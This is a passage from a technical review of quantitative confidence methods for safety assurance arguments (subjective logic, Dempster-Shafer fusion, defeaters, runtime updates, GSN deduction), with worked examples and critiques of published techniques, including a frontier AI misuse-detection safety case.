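| Disbelief, with 30% reliability | (0.078, 0.419, 0.503) | (0.076, 0.408, 0.516) | (0.052, 0.248, 0.700) |

Belief in a catastrophe ranges from 0.03 to 0.32, even though the experts' stated figures stay the same. The result depends more on how the analyst interprets the remaining weight than on whether the analyst uses Dempster's or Yager's rule.

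When the remaining weight is disbelief, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.042, far below either expert's figure. Lohn reasons that two independent experts who both provide evidence against catastrophe should make it less likely. But this assumes that any probability below 0.5 is evidence against catastrophe. Suppose both experts started with a probability of 5%, and separate evidence raised it to 15% for one and 20% for the other. Each has found evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' rule combines their findings into a probability of about 46%. An analyst who doesn't know the experts' starting probabilities can't tell whether the combined figure should be higher or lower than the individual ones.

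Experts on AI risk read many of the same papers, so logarithmic pooling looks more suitable than either of the rules that assume independent evidence. For ordinary probabilities, it also has a property called external Bayesianity, which means that if all the experts learn the same new fact, the analyst gets the same answer by pooling before or after they update.

However, Lohn's formula for triples can give unreasonable results when experts give zeros. Suppose one expert's triple is (0.15, 0, 0.85) and the other's is (0.2, 0.8, 0). The first expert's zero eliminates disbelief, the second's eliminates uncertainty, and rescaling the remaining belief gives (1, 0, 0). The formula has turned beliefs of 15% and 20% in a catastrophe into certainty, which is as bad as Zadeh's example. A plain average of the triples, (0.175, 0.4, 0.425), is much more reasonable here.

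### Challenging a claim

Fusion gives a failed test the same weight as a passed one. A defeater may need different treatment, because it can undermine evidence that the assessor has already counted. Bloomfield and Rushby would resolve defeaters before assigning any numbers, but some may remain when the assessor has to give an opinion. Diemert and Weber (2025) say in *Certus* that few quantitative methods can handle defeaters.

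Herd, Kelly and colleagues developed two operators, the sceptical challenger and the refuting challenger, that reduce belief in a claim when a defeater challenges it (*Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*, 2025). The assessor forms an opinion about the defeater itself, and the more they believe it, the more belief the claim loses. The refuting challenger moves this belief into disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. The sceptical challenger presumably moves it into uncertainty, since the group's later work contrasts refutation with "increased uncertainty".

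Suppose the opinion about the interlock is (0.8, 0.05, 0.15) and belief in the defeater is 0.5. If the operators work in direct proportion, half of the 0.8 moves:

- A sceptical challenge gives (0.4, 0.05, 0.55).
- A refuting challenge gives (0.4, 0.45, 0.15).

If someone reports that the test rig was set up incorrectly, the sceptical version is appropriate, because the tests no longer support the claim but there is no evidence that the interlock fails. The refuting version is appropriate if someone reports that the interlock failed to cut off the x-ray beam in service. Trust discounting would differ slightly from a sceptical challenge, because it would halve the existing disbelief as well.

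Diemert and Weber's language, Certus, handles defeaters with words instead of triples. Engineers rate their confidence on a scale from "zero" to "certain". One built-in operation converts these ratings to scores, gives defeaters negative scores and averages the results. This is easier to inspect than a triple, but an average cannot show whether a low rating comes from strong counter-evidence or weak support.

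### Updating confidence while a system runs

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* combines fusion with the refuting challenger, using the traffic-cone detector as its example. Engineers attach to a claim a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that signals when the claim may no longer hold. For the cone detector, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the detector missed in each video frame and counts the frame as a violation if that share is at least half.

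After every ten frames, the program updates the claim in three steps:

1. It counts frames without a violation as favourable and frames with one as unfavourable, and converts the counts into a triple with W = 2.
2. It merges this triple with the current opinion about the claim by cumulative fusion.
3. It negates the window's triple to get an opinion about a violation, and uses the refuting challenger to move some of the claim's belief into disbelief.

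A clean window gives (0.83, 0, 0.17). It contains nothing to refute, so the claim only gains belief. A window with three violations gives (0.58, 0.25, 0.17). After fusion, a quarter of the claim's belief moves into disbelief if the refutation is directly proportional. The table shows what this bad window does to a hypothetical opinion based on little evidence, and to the detector's full test record. (The researchers added uncertainty to the test record before using it, so their own starting opinion was weaker.)

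| Evidence before the window | Opinion before | After fusion only | After fusion and refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 for, 2 against | (0.800, 0.100, 0.100) | (0.767, 0.167, 0.067) | (0.575, 0.358, 0.067) |
| 2,334 for, 106 against | (0.956, 0.043, 0.001) | (0.955, 0.044, 0.001) | (0.716, 0.283, 0.001) |

The fusion-only column shows what a Bayesian would get by adding the counts. With a long test record, three bad frames hardly change that result, but the refutation cuts belief by a quarter.

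The researchers tried the method in simulated construction zones. In one run, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones were blocking its view. Belief in the claim fell with belief in the indicator and then recovered slowly. By the end, both belief and uncertainty were lower than at the start. A run without violations raised belief and reduced uncertainty, while a short night-time run left some uncertainty because it produced too few frames. The update responded as its designers intended, but these runs don't establish whether the resulting confidence matches the detector's real reliability. The researchers also didn't run a Bayesian update on the same scenes for comparison.

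The main benefit of departing from Bayesian updating is a faster reaction to change. If mud has just covered the camera, a long record of good detections is little help in predicting the next minute, and waiting for failures to outweigh that record would be dangerous. The researchers say they chose quick reactions over exact Bayesian results.

The drawback is that belief no longer has a clear statistical meaning. Each violation counts twice, once in the fusion and once in the refutation. The result also depends on where the windows begin and end. If 40 frames contain four violations, one in each group of ten, four ten-frame windows would move about 29% of the belief into disbelief through refutation, while a single 40-frame window would move less than 10%. A Bayesian would count 36 favourable frames and four unfavourable ones in both cases.

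Recovery can also be slow. If belief based on the full test record fell to 0.716, returning it to 0.95 would take more than 11,000 clean frames. The uncertainty that the researchers add at the start lets belief recover sooner.

The fusion step also combines opinions about different claims, when it should combine opinions about the same one. The test record describes how many cones the detector finds, but the indicator only shows whether it missed at least half of the cones in a frame. A detector that missed two out of every five cones in every frame would never violate the indicator, so each window would raise confidence in its performance. Engineers could avoid this by fusing the runtime counts of cones found and missed, and keeping the indicator as a separate alarm. The alarm could then stop the car at once without requiring a change to the estimate of how well the detector works.

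### Keeping the counts separate for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep the Bayesian approach of adding counts. They divide a component's operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn or rain at night, and keep a separate opinion for each. A failure in fog then lowers confidence in the component's performance in fog but not in clear weather.

The system may not know which situation it is in. If the probability of fog is 0.2 and the probability of clear weather is 0.8, CUBICS records a failure as 0.2 of a failure in fog and 0.8 of a failure in clear weather. This only approximates Bayesian updating, because it ignores the evidence that the failure gives about the situation. If the component fails 75% of the time in fog and 35% of the time in clear weather, Bayes' rule raises the probability of fog to 0.35 after a failure. Splitting the failure 0.2 to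 0.8 therefore makes the component look better in fog than it is. When the system knows the situation for certain, the two methods agree.

In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 observations, the estimates converged on the failure rates the researchers had set. They then ran a detector on labelled photographs of road scenes and counted how many of the people it found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | P with a = 0.5 | u |
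|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The figure for all photographs is a good guide to clear days but a very poor one to fog at dawn or dusk, when the detector missed 17 of 22 people. The success rate differs between situations, but pooling the counts treats it as the same in all of them. Herd and colleagues also combine the opinions for each situation, weighted by how often it occurs. The combined opinion has the same projected probability as the pooled one, 0.653, but its uncertainty is 21 times higher.

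Wrong labels reduce the advantage. When the researchers deliberately moved some clear-day results into the foggy category, the estimate for fog rose visibly because there were so few genuine fog results to offset them. Dividing conditions more finely also leaves less evidence in each category. A truck on a foggy night appeared only once in the test set, and the detector missed it. This gives a projected probability of 1/3 and an uncertainty of 2/3. The result is mainly a reason to collect more photographs of trucks in fog.

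CUBICS has the opposite weakness to the runtime method because it gives old and new observations equal weight. A detector that has deteriorated can therefore keep a good reputation for a long time. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this and propose discounting old evidence as future work. A simple way would be to multiply the old counts by 0.99 before adding each new ten-frame window. The total could then never exceed 1,000 frames' worth of evidence, and recent failures would count for more than old successes without being counted twice.

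## Carrying opinions through a safety argument

Fusion merges several opinions about one claim. An assurance case also has to infer claims from other claims, for example "no cause of overradiation remains" from "the software operates as intended" and "the timer interlock operates correctly". Subjective logic uses multiplication when a claim needs all of its subclaims, co-multiplication when any one of them is enough, and conditional deduction when the inference itself may be weak.

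### When every subclaim must hold

For two independent subclaims, multiplication gives the opinion that both are true. Its disbelief and base rate are

d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂

a = a₁a₂

The projected probabilities multiply as ordinary probabilities do, so P = P₁P₂. That fixes the other two numbers:

b = (P − a(1 − d)) / (1 − a)

u = 1 − b − d

Suppose the opinions about the software and the interlock are both (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with base rates of 0.5. Each projected probability is 0.85, so their product P is 0.7225. The combined base rate a is 0.25 and the combined disbelief d is 0.19, so the combined opinion is (0.69, 0.19, 0.12).

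The belief of 0.69 is higher than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 because the base rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Less of the uncertainty now counts in the claim's favour, so multiplication moves some of it into belief to keep P at 0.7225. The effect can be large. If the evidence proves the software subclaim and nobody has tested the interlock, multiplication gives (0.33, 0, 0.67), a belief of one third that both work.

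Dempster-Shafer theory has no base rate to preserve, so it multiplies the beliefs. This gives (0, 0, 1) for the untested interlock and (0.64, 0.19, 0.17) for the first example. An assessor who wants belief to mean weight assigned on the basis of evidence should report these figures, and use the multiplication operator for the projected probability.

### When any one subclaim is enough

Co-multiplication is the mirror image. Belief now grows, because the claim holds if either subclaim does:

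b = b₁ + b₂ − b₁b₂

a = a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂

The projected probability is P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂), the uncertainty is u = (P − b) / a, and the disbelief is 1 − b − u. The same two opinions of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) now give (0.96, 0.02, 0.02).

The choice of operator therefore changes belief from 0.69 to 0.96 on the same evidence, and the diagram doesn't always show which one to use. Heimdahl (2015), presenting the approach of Duan and colleagues, fuses the evidence within the software and hardware branches of the x-ray example and then joins the branches with a logical OR. An OR suits the claim that nobody will receive too high a dose, if a working interlock cuts the beam whatever the software does. But the top claim is that no cause of overradiation remains, which requires both subclaims to be true.

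### When the step itself may be weak

A true subclaim may still give poor support to the claim above it. Conditional deduction handles this with two further opinions, one about the conclusion if the premise holds and one about the conclusion if the premise fails. Herd and colleagues explained the operator in 2024 through the law of total probability:

P(conclusion) = P(premise) × P(conclusion if premise holds) + P(premise fails) × P(conclusion if premise fails)

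Leaving out the last term would treat a failed premise as proof that the conclusion is false. Suppose an interlock's test results have a 0.8 probability of being trustworthy, and the interlock is 95% likely to work if they are. The interlock may still work if the results are untrustworthy. If it has an even chance of working in that case, the overall probability that it works is 0.86. Leaving out the last term would give 0.76.

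In the roadworks-sign example from the same 2024 work, the premise is the assumption about the camera and the weather. The second opinion is about resilience, meaning whether the car detects that the assumption has failed and switches the function off.

With full opinions instead of probabilities, deduction takes a weighted average of three opinions about the conclusion. The premise's belief is the weight on the opinion that applies if the premise is true, and its disbelief is the weight on the opinion that applies if the premise is false. Its uncertainty is the weight on the opinion an assessor would hold while knowing nothing about the premise. Jøsang's rule calculates this third opinion's probability using the premise's base rate, and makes the opinion as uncertain as the two conditional opinions allow.

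Suppose a premise has the opinion (0.7, 0.3, 0) and the first conditional is (0.95, 0, 0.05). If the second conditional is (0, 1, 0), the conclusion gets (0.665, 0.3, 0.035). If it is vacuous, the conclusion gets (0.665, 0, 0.335). The belief is the same in both cases, but the disbelief in the first indicates substantial evidence of a fault, while the uncertainty in the second indicates that much of the evidence has turned out to be worthless.

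### A complete example

Herd and colleagues' 2026 method for whole GSN diagrams uses the three operators together with fusion. It treats every link that carries support as a deduction. When several subclaims support a goal, the method first combines them and then applies a single deduction to the result.

The example has a top goal, G1, which requires both G2 and G3. G2 is the claim that engineers have mitigated the first hazard. G4 and G5 each support it independently, though G5 has no evidence yet. G3 holds if either of two alternative mitigation measures works, and G6 and G7 each cover one of these measures. Three pieces of evidence, Sn1 to Sn3, support G4, G6 and G7.

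For every link, the conclusion gets (0.95, 0, 0.05) if the premise holds and (0, 1, 0) if it fails. With these settings, deduction reduces to simple arithmetic on the premise's b, d and u:

b′ = 0.95b, d′ = d, u′ = u + 0.05b

The researchers ran the argument with three sets of inputs. When the opinions about all the evidence are vacuous, so are the opinions about every goal, and the top opinion is (0, 0, 1). The table shows how the opinions in the other two sets carry up through the argument. In the mixed set, the opinions are (0.9, 0, 0.1) for Sn1, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for Sn2 and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for Sn3.

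| Goal | How the opinion is formed | Evidence fully believed | Mixed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| G4 | Deduction from Sn1 | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.86, 0, 0.14) |
| G5 | No evidence | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| G2 | Fusion of G4 and G5, then deduction | (0.91, 0, 0.09) | (0.82, 0, 0.18) |
| G6 | Deduction from Sn2 | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) |
| G7 | Deduction from Sn3 | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) |
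| G3 | Co-multiplication of G6 and G7, then deduction | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) |
| G1 | Multiplication of G2 and G3, then deduction | (0.86, 0, 0.14) | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) |

Even with fully believed evidence, the top goal has an uncertainty of 0.14, all from the links. The two links leading to G2 leave an uncertainty of about 0.09. (Simple arithmetic gives a belief in G2 of 0.90 instead of the printed 0.91, but the top result is the same.) Either of the two alternatives under G3 is enough to support it, so their joint uncertainty is only 0.0025, but the link up to G3 raises it to 0.05. Multiplying G2 by G3 gives an uncertainty of about 0.09, and the final link adds nearly 0.05.

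The multiplication operator used here makes this result slightly more favourable. If the assessor simply multiplied the beliefs in G2 and G3, as in Dempster-Shafer theory, the top opinion would be (0.82, 0, 0.18).

More testing of the same three items can't reduce the 0.14, since the assessor already fully believes the evidence. Making the opinion about G5 as strong as the one about G4 would raise the top belief only from 0.86 to 0.87. It would help more to justify the links, starting with the last one, because everything passes through it.

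In the mixed case, disbelief is 0.10 and 0.30 in the two alternatives but 0.05 at G3, because G3 fails only if both alternatives fail. The printed triples omit the base rate needed to convert each one to a single probability. A base rate of 0.5 would turn (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) into 0.845. But multiplying two subclaims with base rates of 0.5 gives a base rate of 0.25, which would make the result 0.79.

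The top goal, G1, also depends on an assumption, A1. An assessor can leave A1 as a condition, so that the result reads "G1, given A1", or absorb it into the opinion on G1 with one more deduction. An assessor who absorbs it should mark it as used, because someone may otherwise discount for it again higher in the argument. Herd and colleagues tried three opinions about A1: (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0, 1, 0). They label the last one "full uncertainty", although its numbers mean total disbelief. Confidence in G1 fell as belief in A1 fell. If a false assumption defeats G1 outright, the second opinion cuts belief in G1 from 0.74 to about 0.45, a larger drop than the mixed evidence caused.

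### Earlier schemes

The scheme of Duan and colleagues makes no allowance for doubt about the reasoning, so a fused opinion about the evidence becomes the opinion about the claim. They concluded that real assurance cases might need more complex operators.

In 2017, Yuan and colleagues supplied templates for one-to-one, conjunctive, disjunctive and alternative arguments. As Herd and colleagues describe it, this scheme uses the same operators in a different order. For alternatives, each subclaim goes through its own deduction before co-multiplication or fusion combines the results. This order assigns no uncertainty to the way the author split the claim. With fully believed evidence and the same link values, it would give G3 a belief of about 0.99, compared with 0.95 when a deduction follows the combination. The lower figure is safer if one mistake could undermine both alternatives, for instance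 if both measures rely on the same sensor to detect the hazard.

Researchers working with Dempster-Shafer theory arrived at similar templates. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* fixes disbelief at zero and multiplies confidence in a single premise by a factor p for the strength of the inference. For two alternatives with strengths p and q, and confidences g₁ and g₂, confidence in the claim is

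p·g₁ + q·g₂ − p·q·g₁·g₂

When both inferences are perfect, confidences of 0.5 and 0.75 combine to 0.875.

Its rule for a claim that needs all of its subclaims is less convincing. Each subclaim has a weight, and confidence in the claim cannot exceed the average weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.4, complete confidence in both subclaims gives the claim a confidence of only 0.6. An assessor who gives a hazard a low weight because it hardly matters therefore lowers confidence in the whole claim.

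*Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024) represents the relation between premises and conclusion as logical expressions, assigns Dempster-Shafer masses to each expression and derives a formula for the conclusion. When a claim has several premises, the method records how well each one supports the conclusion alone and how well they support it jointly. This is more precise than making a single deduction after combining the premises, but experts have to supply more values. The paper includes a procedure for eliciting these values and a purely qualitative version of the method.

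### Ordinary probabilities

Without triples, the simplest method is to multiply the probabilities of all the subclaims, which assumes that they are independent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence:

confidence in the claim ≥ 1 − (doubt₁ + doubt₂ + … + doubtₙ)

This lower bound holds no matter how the subclaims depend on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby used both methods before deciding that neither suits most arguments. They now choose a formula based on why an argument has several subclaims. The table gives their results for subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

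| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, any dependence | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Separate parts, equally important | Plain average | 0.85 |
| Separate parts, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Weighted average | 0.865 |
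| One covers everything the others do | Highest value | 0.9 |
| Diverse support for one claim | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

(In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidences in the later subclaims given that the earlier ones are true.)

The formula for diverse support is the probability version of co-multiplication. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it with software that should contain no unreachable code. If testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis (examining the program without running it) gives 90%, the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by their confidence in a sideclaim, a condition that the step needs. In this example, the sideclaim is that the two methods are diverse and independent. At 90% confidence in the sideclaim, the result is 89.5%.

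That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding static analysis has made matters worse. The multiplication treats a failed sideclaim as if it left no confidence at all. If the two methods turn out to overlap completely, the assessor still has the 95% from testing. Deduction with a second conditional takes this into account:

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905

Their formula for separate parts suits arguments that divide a system by hazard, component or operating condition. In their example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the concerns, a second for 30% and everything else for 10%. Confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three subclaims give a weighted average of 90.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby interpret this as the share of all concerns that the argument has dealt with, and it is a sensible estimate of that. It can't be the probability that all three subclaims are true, because that probability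 can't exceed 80%, the confidence in the least certain subclaim. Asking experts "how likely is it that this subclaim is true?" therefore gives the wrong inputs for the formula.

### Seven components at 99.3%

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the two older methods to part of a safety case for the claim that an advanced AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The claim in this part is that if somebody uses the AI for a new type of attack, the developer will find out and take the system offline within seven days. It has three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and the system goes offline within another day.

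The argument requires seven numbers: one for the evidence behind each of the three subclaims, one for the sideclaim attached to each, and one for the sideclaim that the three subclaims together are enough. With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the evidence, the product came to 0.2. The sum-of-doubts calculation gave a result below zero, which the researchers rounded up to 0. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example and defended the product in this case because each subclaim is already conditional on the one before it. For example, an attack must be detected before anyone can respond to it.

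Barrett and colleagues then asked how good the seven numbers would have to be for 95% confidence at the top. If all seven are equal, the two methods nearly agree:

product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927

sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 0.9929

Every component therefore needs about 99.3%, and this is only a fragment of a full argument. An argument with a hundred such components would need about 99.95% for each. By the earlier calculation, 99.3% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 493 tests without a failure, compared with 298 for 95% confidence. Some claims can't be tested hundreds of times, such as the claim that a company will notice a kind of attack that doesn't yet exist.

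Barrett and colleagues caution that the result depends on their assumption that the top claim needs every component. Diverse arguments for the same claim might do better.

Triples have the same problem, because multiplication in subjective logic also multiplies the projected probabilities. Seven independent opinions would each need a projected probability of about 0.993. Belief also falls over long chains of reasoning. With Herd and colleagues' link values, 14 deductions in a row, starting from fully believed evidence, would leave a belief below 0.5. The triple does at least show that belief fell because of uncertainty about the reasoning, not because anyone found evidence against the claim.

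### What the assessor has to supply

The small 2026 example contains six deductions, each with two conditional opinions. Accounting for the assumption takes one more, about G1 if A1 is false. That makes 13 conditional opinions, compared with four opinions about the evidence and the assumption. Herd and colleagues avoided most of the work by giving every link the same values, but in a real case each link would need its own. They accept that the number of conditional opinions grows with the size of the argument and that assessors will need a structured way to obtain them. They also cite a recent study in which the main worry about quantitative methods was the extra effort, along with poor guidance on creating and interpreting them.

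The second conditional is usually harder because engineers seldom collect data on what happens when a premise fails. When that data is missing, Herd and colleagues recommend choosing a cautious opinion with high disbelief and documenting that choice. This keeps belief low, but the high disbelief represents counter-evidence that nobody has found. A vacuous opinion is more accurate if a failed premise would only remove support for the claim, while high disbelief is appropriate if the claim can't be true without the premise.

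The other difficulty is that multiplication, co-multiplication and cumulative fusion all assume independence. Wrongly assuming it is much more dangerous when any one subclaim is enough than when all must hold. If a claim needs two subclaims, each with a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.81, and the true value lies between 0.8 and 0.9 whatever the dependence. If either subclaim is enough, assuming independence gives 0.99, but the true value could be as low as 0.9, which would make the doubt ten times larger than the assessor reported.

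Assessors short of time should therefore check the alternatives first for a dataset, model or sensor that both branches share. If they can't rule one out, they can replace the combined probability with the higher of the two and see whether the verdict on the top claim changes. If it does, Bloomfield and Rushby would model the dependence in a Bayesian network, but only for that step.

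## Checking whether the computed confidence can be trusted

An assessor can apply every formula correctly and still get a triple that misrepresents the evidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) looked for such failures in twelve published techniques. Five of these use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, including Jøsang's triangle, and one uses weighted averages. They got implausible results from nine. An assessor can repeat most of their checks on a new argument with a spreadsheet.

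### Why one counterexample matters

People who propose a technique usually support it with a worked example that gives a sensible result. That is weak evidence, because many bad formulas would do the same for that example. A single implausible result is more informative, because it proves that the output isn't reliable in every case. The proposers then have to show how often the technique goes wrong. Such a result doesn't prove that the technique is bad on average or that the theory behind it is mistaken, and Graydon and Holloway claim neither.

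They recalculated each published example, then changed it as little as possible, keeping the original weights and formulas so that nobody could blame the result on misuse. They couldn't properly test the three techniques without a counterexample, because two had no replicable worked example and the third had one that was too unclear to vary sensibly.

Recalculation alone exposed some problems. Duan and colleagues' figures for the airport x-ray machine didn't fit Jøsang's current equations because they were calculated with an older version, which in effect sets the prior weight W to 1 instead of 2. Their opinion about the formal verification results, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), corresponds to nine observations in the older version and 18 in the current one. One printed figure was also wrong. Cyra and Górski hadn't published the functions that rescale their assessors' ratings, so checking their example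 required their own software. Anyone who receives a triple without W, the base rates and the operators will have similar trouble checking it.

### One bad result among many good ones

To test for masking, an assessor replaces the evidence for one subclaim with strong counter-evidence and sees how far the top claim moves.

Graydon and Holloway tried this on a Dempster-Shafer technique by Ayoub and colleagues. The top claim is that engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards. Graydon and Holloway increased the number of hazards in the original example from two to 21. Formal verification supports the first 20, each with an opinion of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A fault tree and tests support the last, with a combined opinion of (0.815, 0.111, 0.074). The technique averages these opinions, which gives the top claim an opinion of (0.801, 0.101, 0.099).

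Suppose somebody entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, and the opinion about that hazard becomes (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). Belief in the top claim falls only from 0.801 to 0.765. Ayoub and colleagues rejected an argument whose uncertainty was high relative to its belief. Here uncertainty is still below 0.1, so the argument would pass that test.

A proof from the wrong premises amounts to missing evidence, so (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) would describe it better. When Graydon and Holloway tried those values too, belief was again 0.765 and uncertainty rose only to 0.137. The average therefore hides missing evidence as well as counter-evidence.

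Ordinary probabilities can hide a bad result in the same way. One of the Bayesian-network techniques, which also uses a weighted average, calculates confidence in a system that depends on a pitot probe, an instrument for measuring airspeed. When Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs to show that the probe fails too often, the most likely level of confidence in the top claim dropped only from "high" to "medium".

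Subjective logic's multiplication operator behaves very differently from a plain average. The table compares the two for 20 independent subclaims, each with a base rate of 0.5.

| Opinion about each subclaim | Rule | Top claim | Top claim if one subclaim is (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | Average | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.76, 0.14, 0.10) |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | Multiplication | (0.04, 0.88, 0.08) | (0.003, 0.986, 0.010) |
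| (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | Average | (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | (0.94, 0.05, 0.01) |
| (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | Multiplication | (0.860, 0.095, 0.045) | (0.065, 0.909, 0.026) |

Multiplication makes the bad subclaim visible in the top claim, where belief falls from 0.86 to 0.065 despite strong evidence for the other 19. The drawback is that 20 fairly good subclaims produce a disbelief of 0.88 even when none of them is bad, as the second row shows. The arithmetic is right for those inputs, since an assessor who gives each of 20 hazards a 15% chance of being unmitigated should expect about three to be unmitigated.

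Bloomfield and Rushby reply that masking does not threaten their method, because assessors start calculating only after they have judged every subclaim true and dealt with every defeater. They would stop the assessment at a subclaim with an opinion like (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). Users of triples can adopt this rule by listing every subclaim with substantial disbelief or uncertainty and investigating each one before calculating the top claim.

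The rule helps less when a subclaim is merely weaker than the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one subclaim among many. If 19 subclaims have 95% confidence and one has 60%, the average is 93%. Somebody has to look at the individual figures to notice the 60%, whichever method they use.

### Dividing the same hazards differently

A team can list a dangerous state as one hazard or split it into several, so the number of hazards is partly the team's choice. The calculated confidence shouldn't depend much on this choice.

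To test whether the computed confidence can be trusted, Graydon and Holloway merged the first 19 hazards in their example into one and left the evidence unchanged. They report that belief in the top claim fell from 0.765 to 0.079, but they appear to have added up the beliefs for the three remaining hazards and still divided by the original 21. Dividing by three gives a belief of 0.555, a disbelief of 0.370 and an uncertainty of 0.075. Belief therefore falls much less than they report, though the drop is still large for a change only in how the hazards are grouped.

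Equal weights cause the drop. If the merged hazard keeps a weight of 19, belief returns to 0.765. An assessor who uses averages should therefore base the weights on risk and keep the total weight of a group of hazards the same however the team divides the group. This removes the sensitivity to scope but not the masking.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's version, two subclaims have confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They consider such examples contrived, arguing that a real argument divides naturally and that a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole campaign.

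This defence of the plain average works only if confidence in each of the ten parts falls to about 75%. That might happen if each part has only a tenth of the tests. But if one proof covers all ten parts, confidence in a part can't be lower than confidence in the whole, because the whole is true only if every part is. Fixed weights are a better answer, and Bloomfield and Rushby's formula already includes weights.

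Multiplication is even more sensitive to scope. Merging 19 of the 20 subclaims at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) into a single subclaim with the same opinion reduces disbelief in the top claim from 0.88 to 0.19. The lower figure is closer to the truth if one verification tool produced all 19 results, because a fault in the tool could invalidate them together, while the higher figure is closer if 19 teams worked separately. An assessor who can't tell which case applies should calculate both figures and see whether the verdict changes.

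### Cyra and Górski's ratings

Cyra and Górski's technique multiplies beliefs when a claim needs all of its premises. To test it, Graydon and Holloway wrote a typical safety argument with 20 hazards. The top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on two others: that the team has identified all significant hazards, and that it has adequately mitigated every identified hazard. They varied only the ratings for the 20 hazards and ran the argument through Cyra and Górski's software.

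| Ratings for the 20 hazards | Every identified hazard is mitigated | The system is acceptably safe |
|---|---|---|
| 19 certain, one acceptable with very high confidence | Acceptable, very high confidence | Acceptable, very high confidence |
| 19 certain, one with strong evidence against mitigation | Opposable, very high confidence | Lack of confidence |
| 19 certain, one with almost no evidence | Acceptable, very low confidence | Acceptable, very low confidence |
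| 4 certain, 13 very high confidence, 3 high confidence | Acceptable, low confidence | Acceptable, very low confidence |
| 4 certain, 1 very high confidence, 15 high confidence | Acceptable, very low confidence | Lack of confidence |

("Opposable" is the second-worst of the four verdicts.)

Graydon and Holloway object that small doubts about individual hazards combine into large doubt about the system, as in the fourth row. This objection relies on intuition, which may be wrong here. On Cyra and Górski's scale, "very high confidence" leaves an uncertainty of 0.2 and "high confidence" leaves 0.4. If a claim needs 20 things to be true and 16 of them are this uncertain, very low confidence is a reasonable result. However, people who say "very high confidence" may mean something much stronger than 0.8, in which case the problem is the scale rather than the multiplication.

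Their other objection is that ordinary doubts spread over many hazards get the same final rating as a serious problem with one, so any pass mark that rejects the system with an unmitigated hazard would also reject the system in the last row. The final column does give both systems the same rating, but the middle column distinguishes them. It rates the system with the unmitigated hazard "opposable" with very high confidence, and the system in the last row "acceptable" with very low confidence.

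The distinction disappears in the last step of the argument. Graydon and Holloway treated the premises of that step as sufficient for safety but not necessary, so a failed premise presumably removes support without counting against the claim. An unmitigated hazard, however, is normally a reason to think a system unsafe. The assessor can preserve that information in subjective logic by giving the step a second conditional with high disbelief instead of a vacuous one. Printing the triples for every level also helps, since the top one may have lost the information a reader most needs.

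### A failed test in the x-ray argument

Cumulative fusion can let favourable evidence cancel a failed test. Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence about the x-ray machine's software to include a conflict. A complete proof shows that the source code meets its specification, with an opinion of (0.95, 0, 0.05), but a unit test fails, with an opinion of (0, 0.95, 0.05). They then added a clean inspection of the source code, with an opinion of (0.6, 0, 0.4).

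The table shows the results with Duan and colleagues' logical OR and with multiplication, which suits a top claim that needs both branches. The base rates are 0.5.

| Evidence about the software | Software claim | Top claim with OR | Top claim with multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | (0.70, 0.22, 0.08) | (0.94, 0.03, 0.02) | (0.60, 0.33, 0.07) |
| Proof succeeds, test fails | (0.49, 0.49, 0.03) | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.41, 0.56, 0.03) |
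| Clean inspection added | (0.51, 0.47, 0.02) | (0.91, 0.07, 0.02) | (0.42, 0.55, 0.03) |

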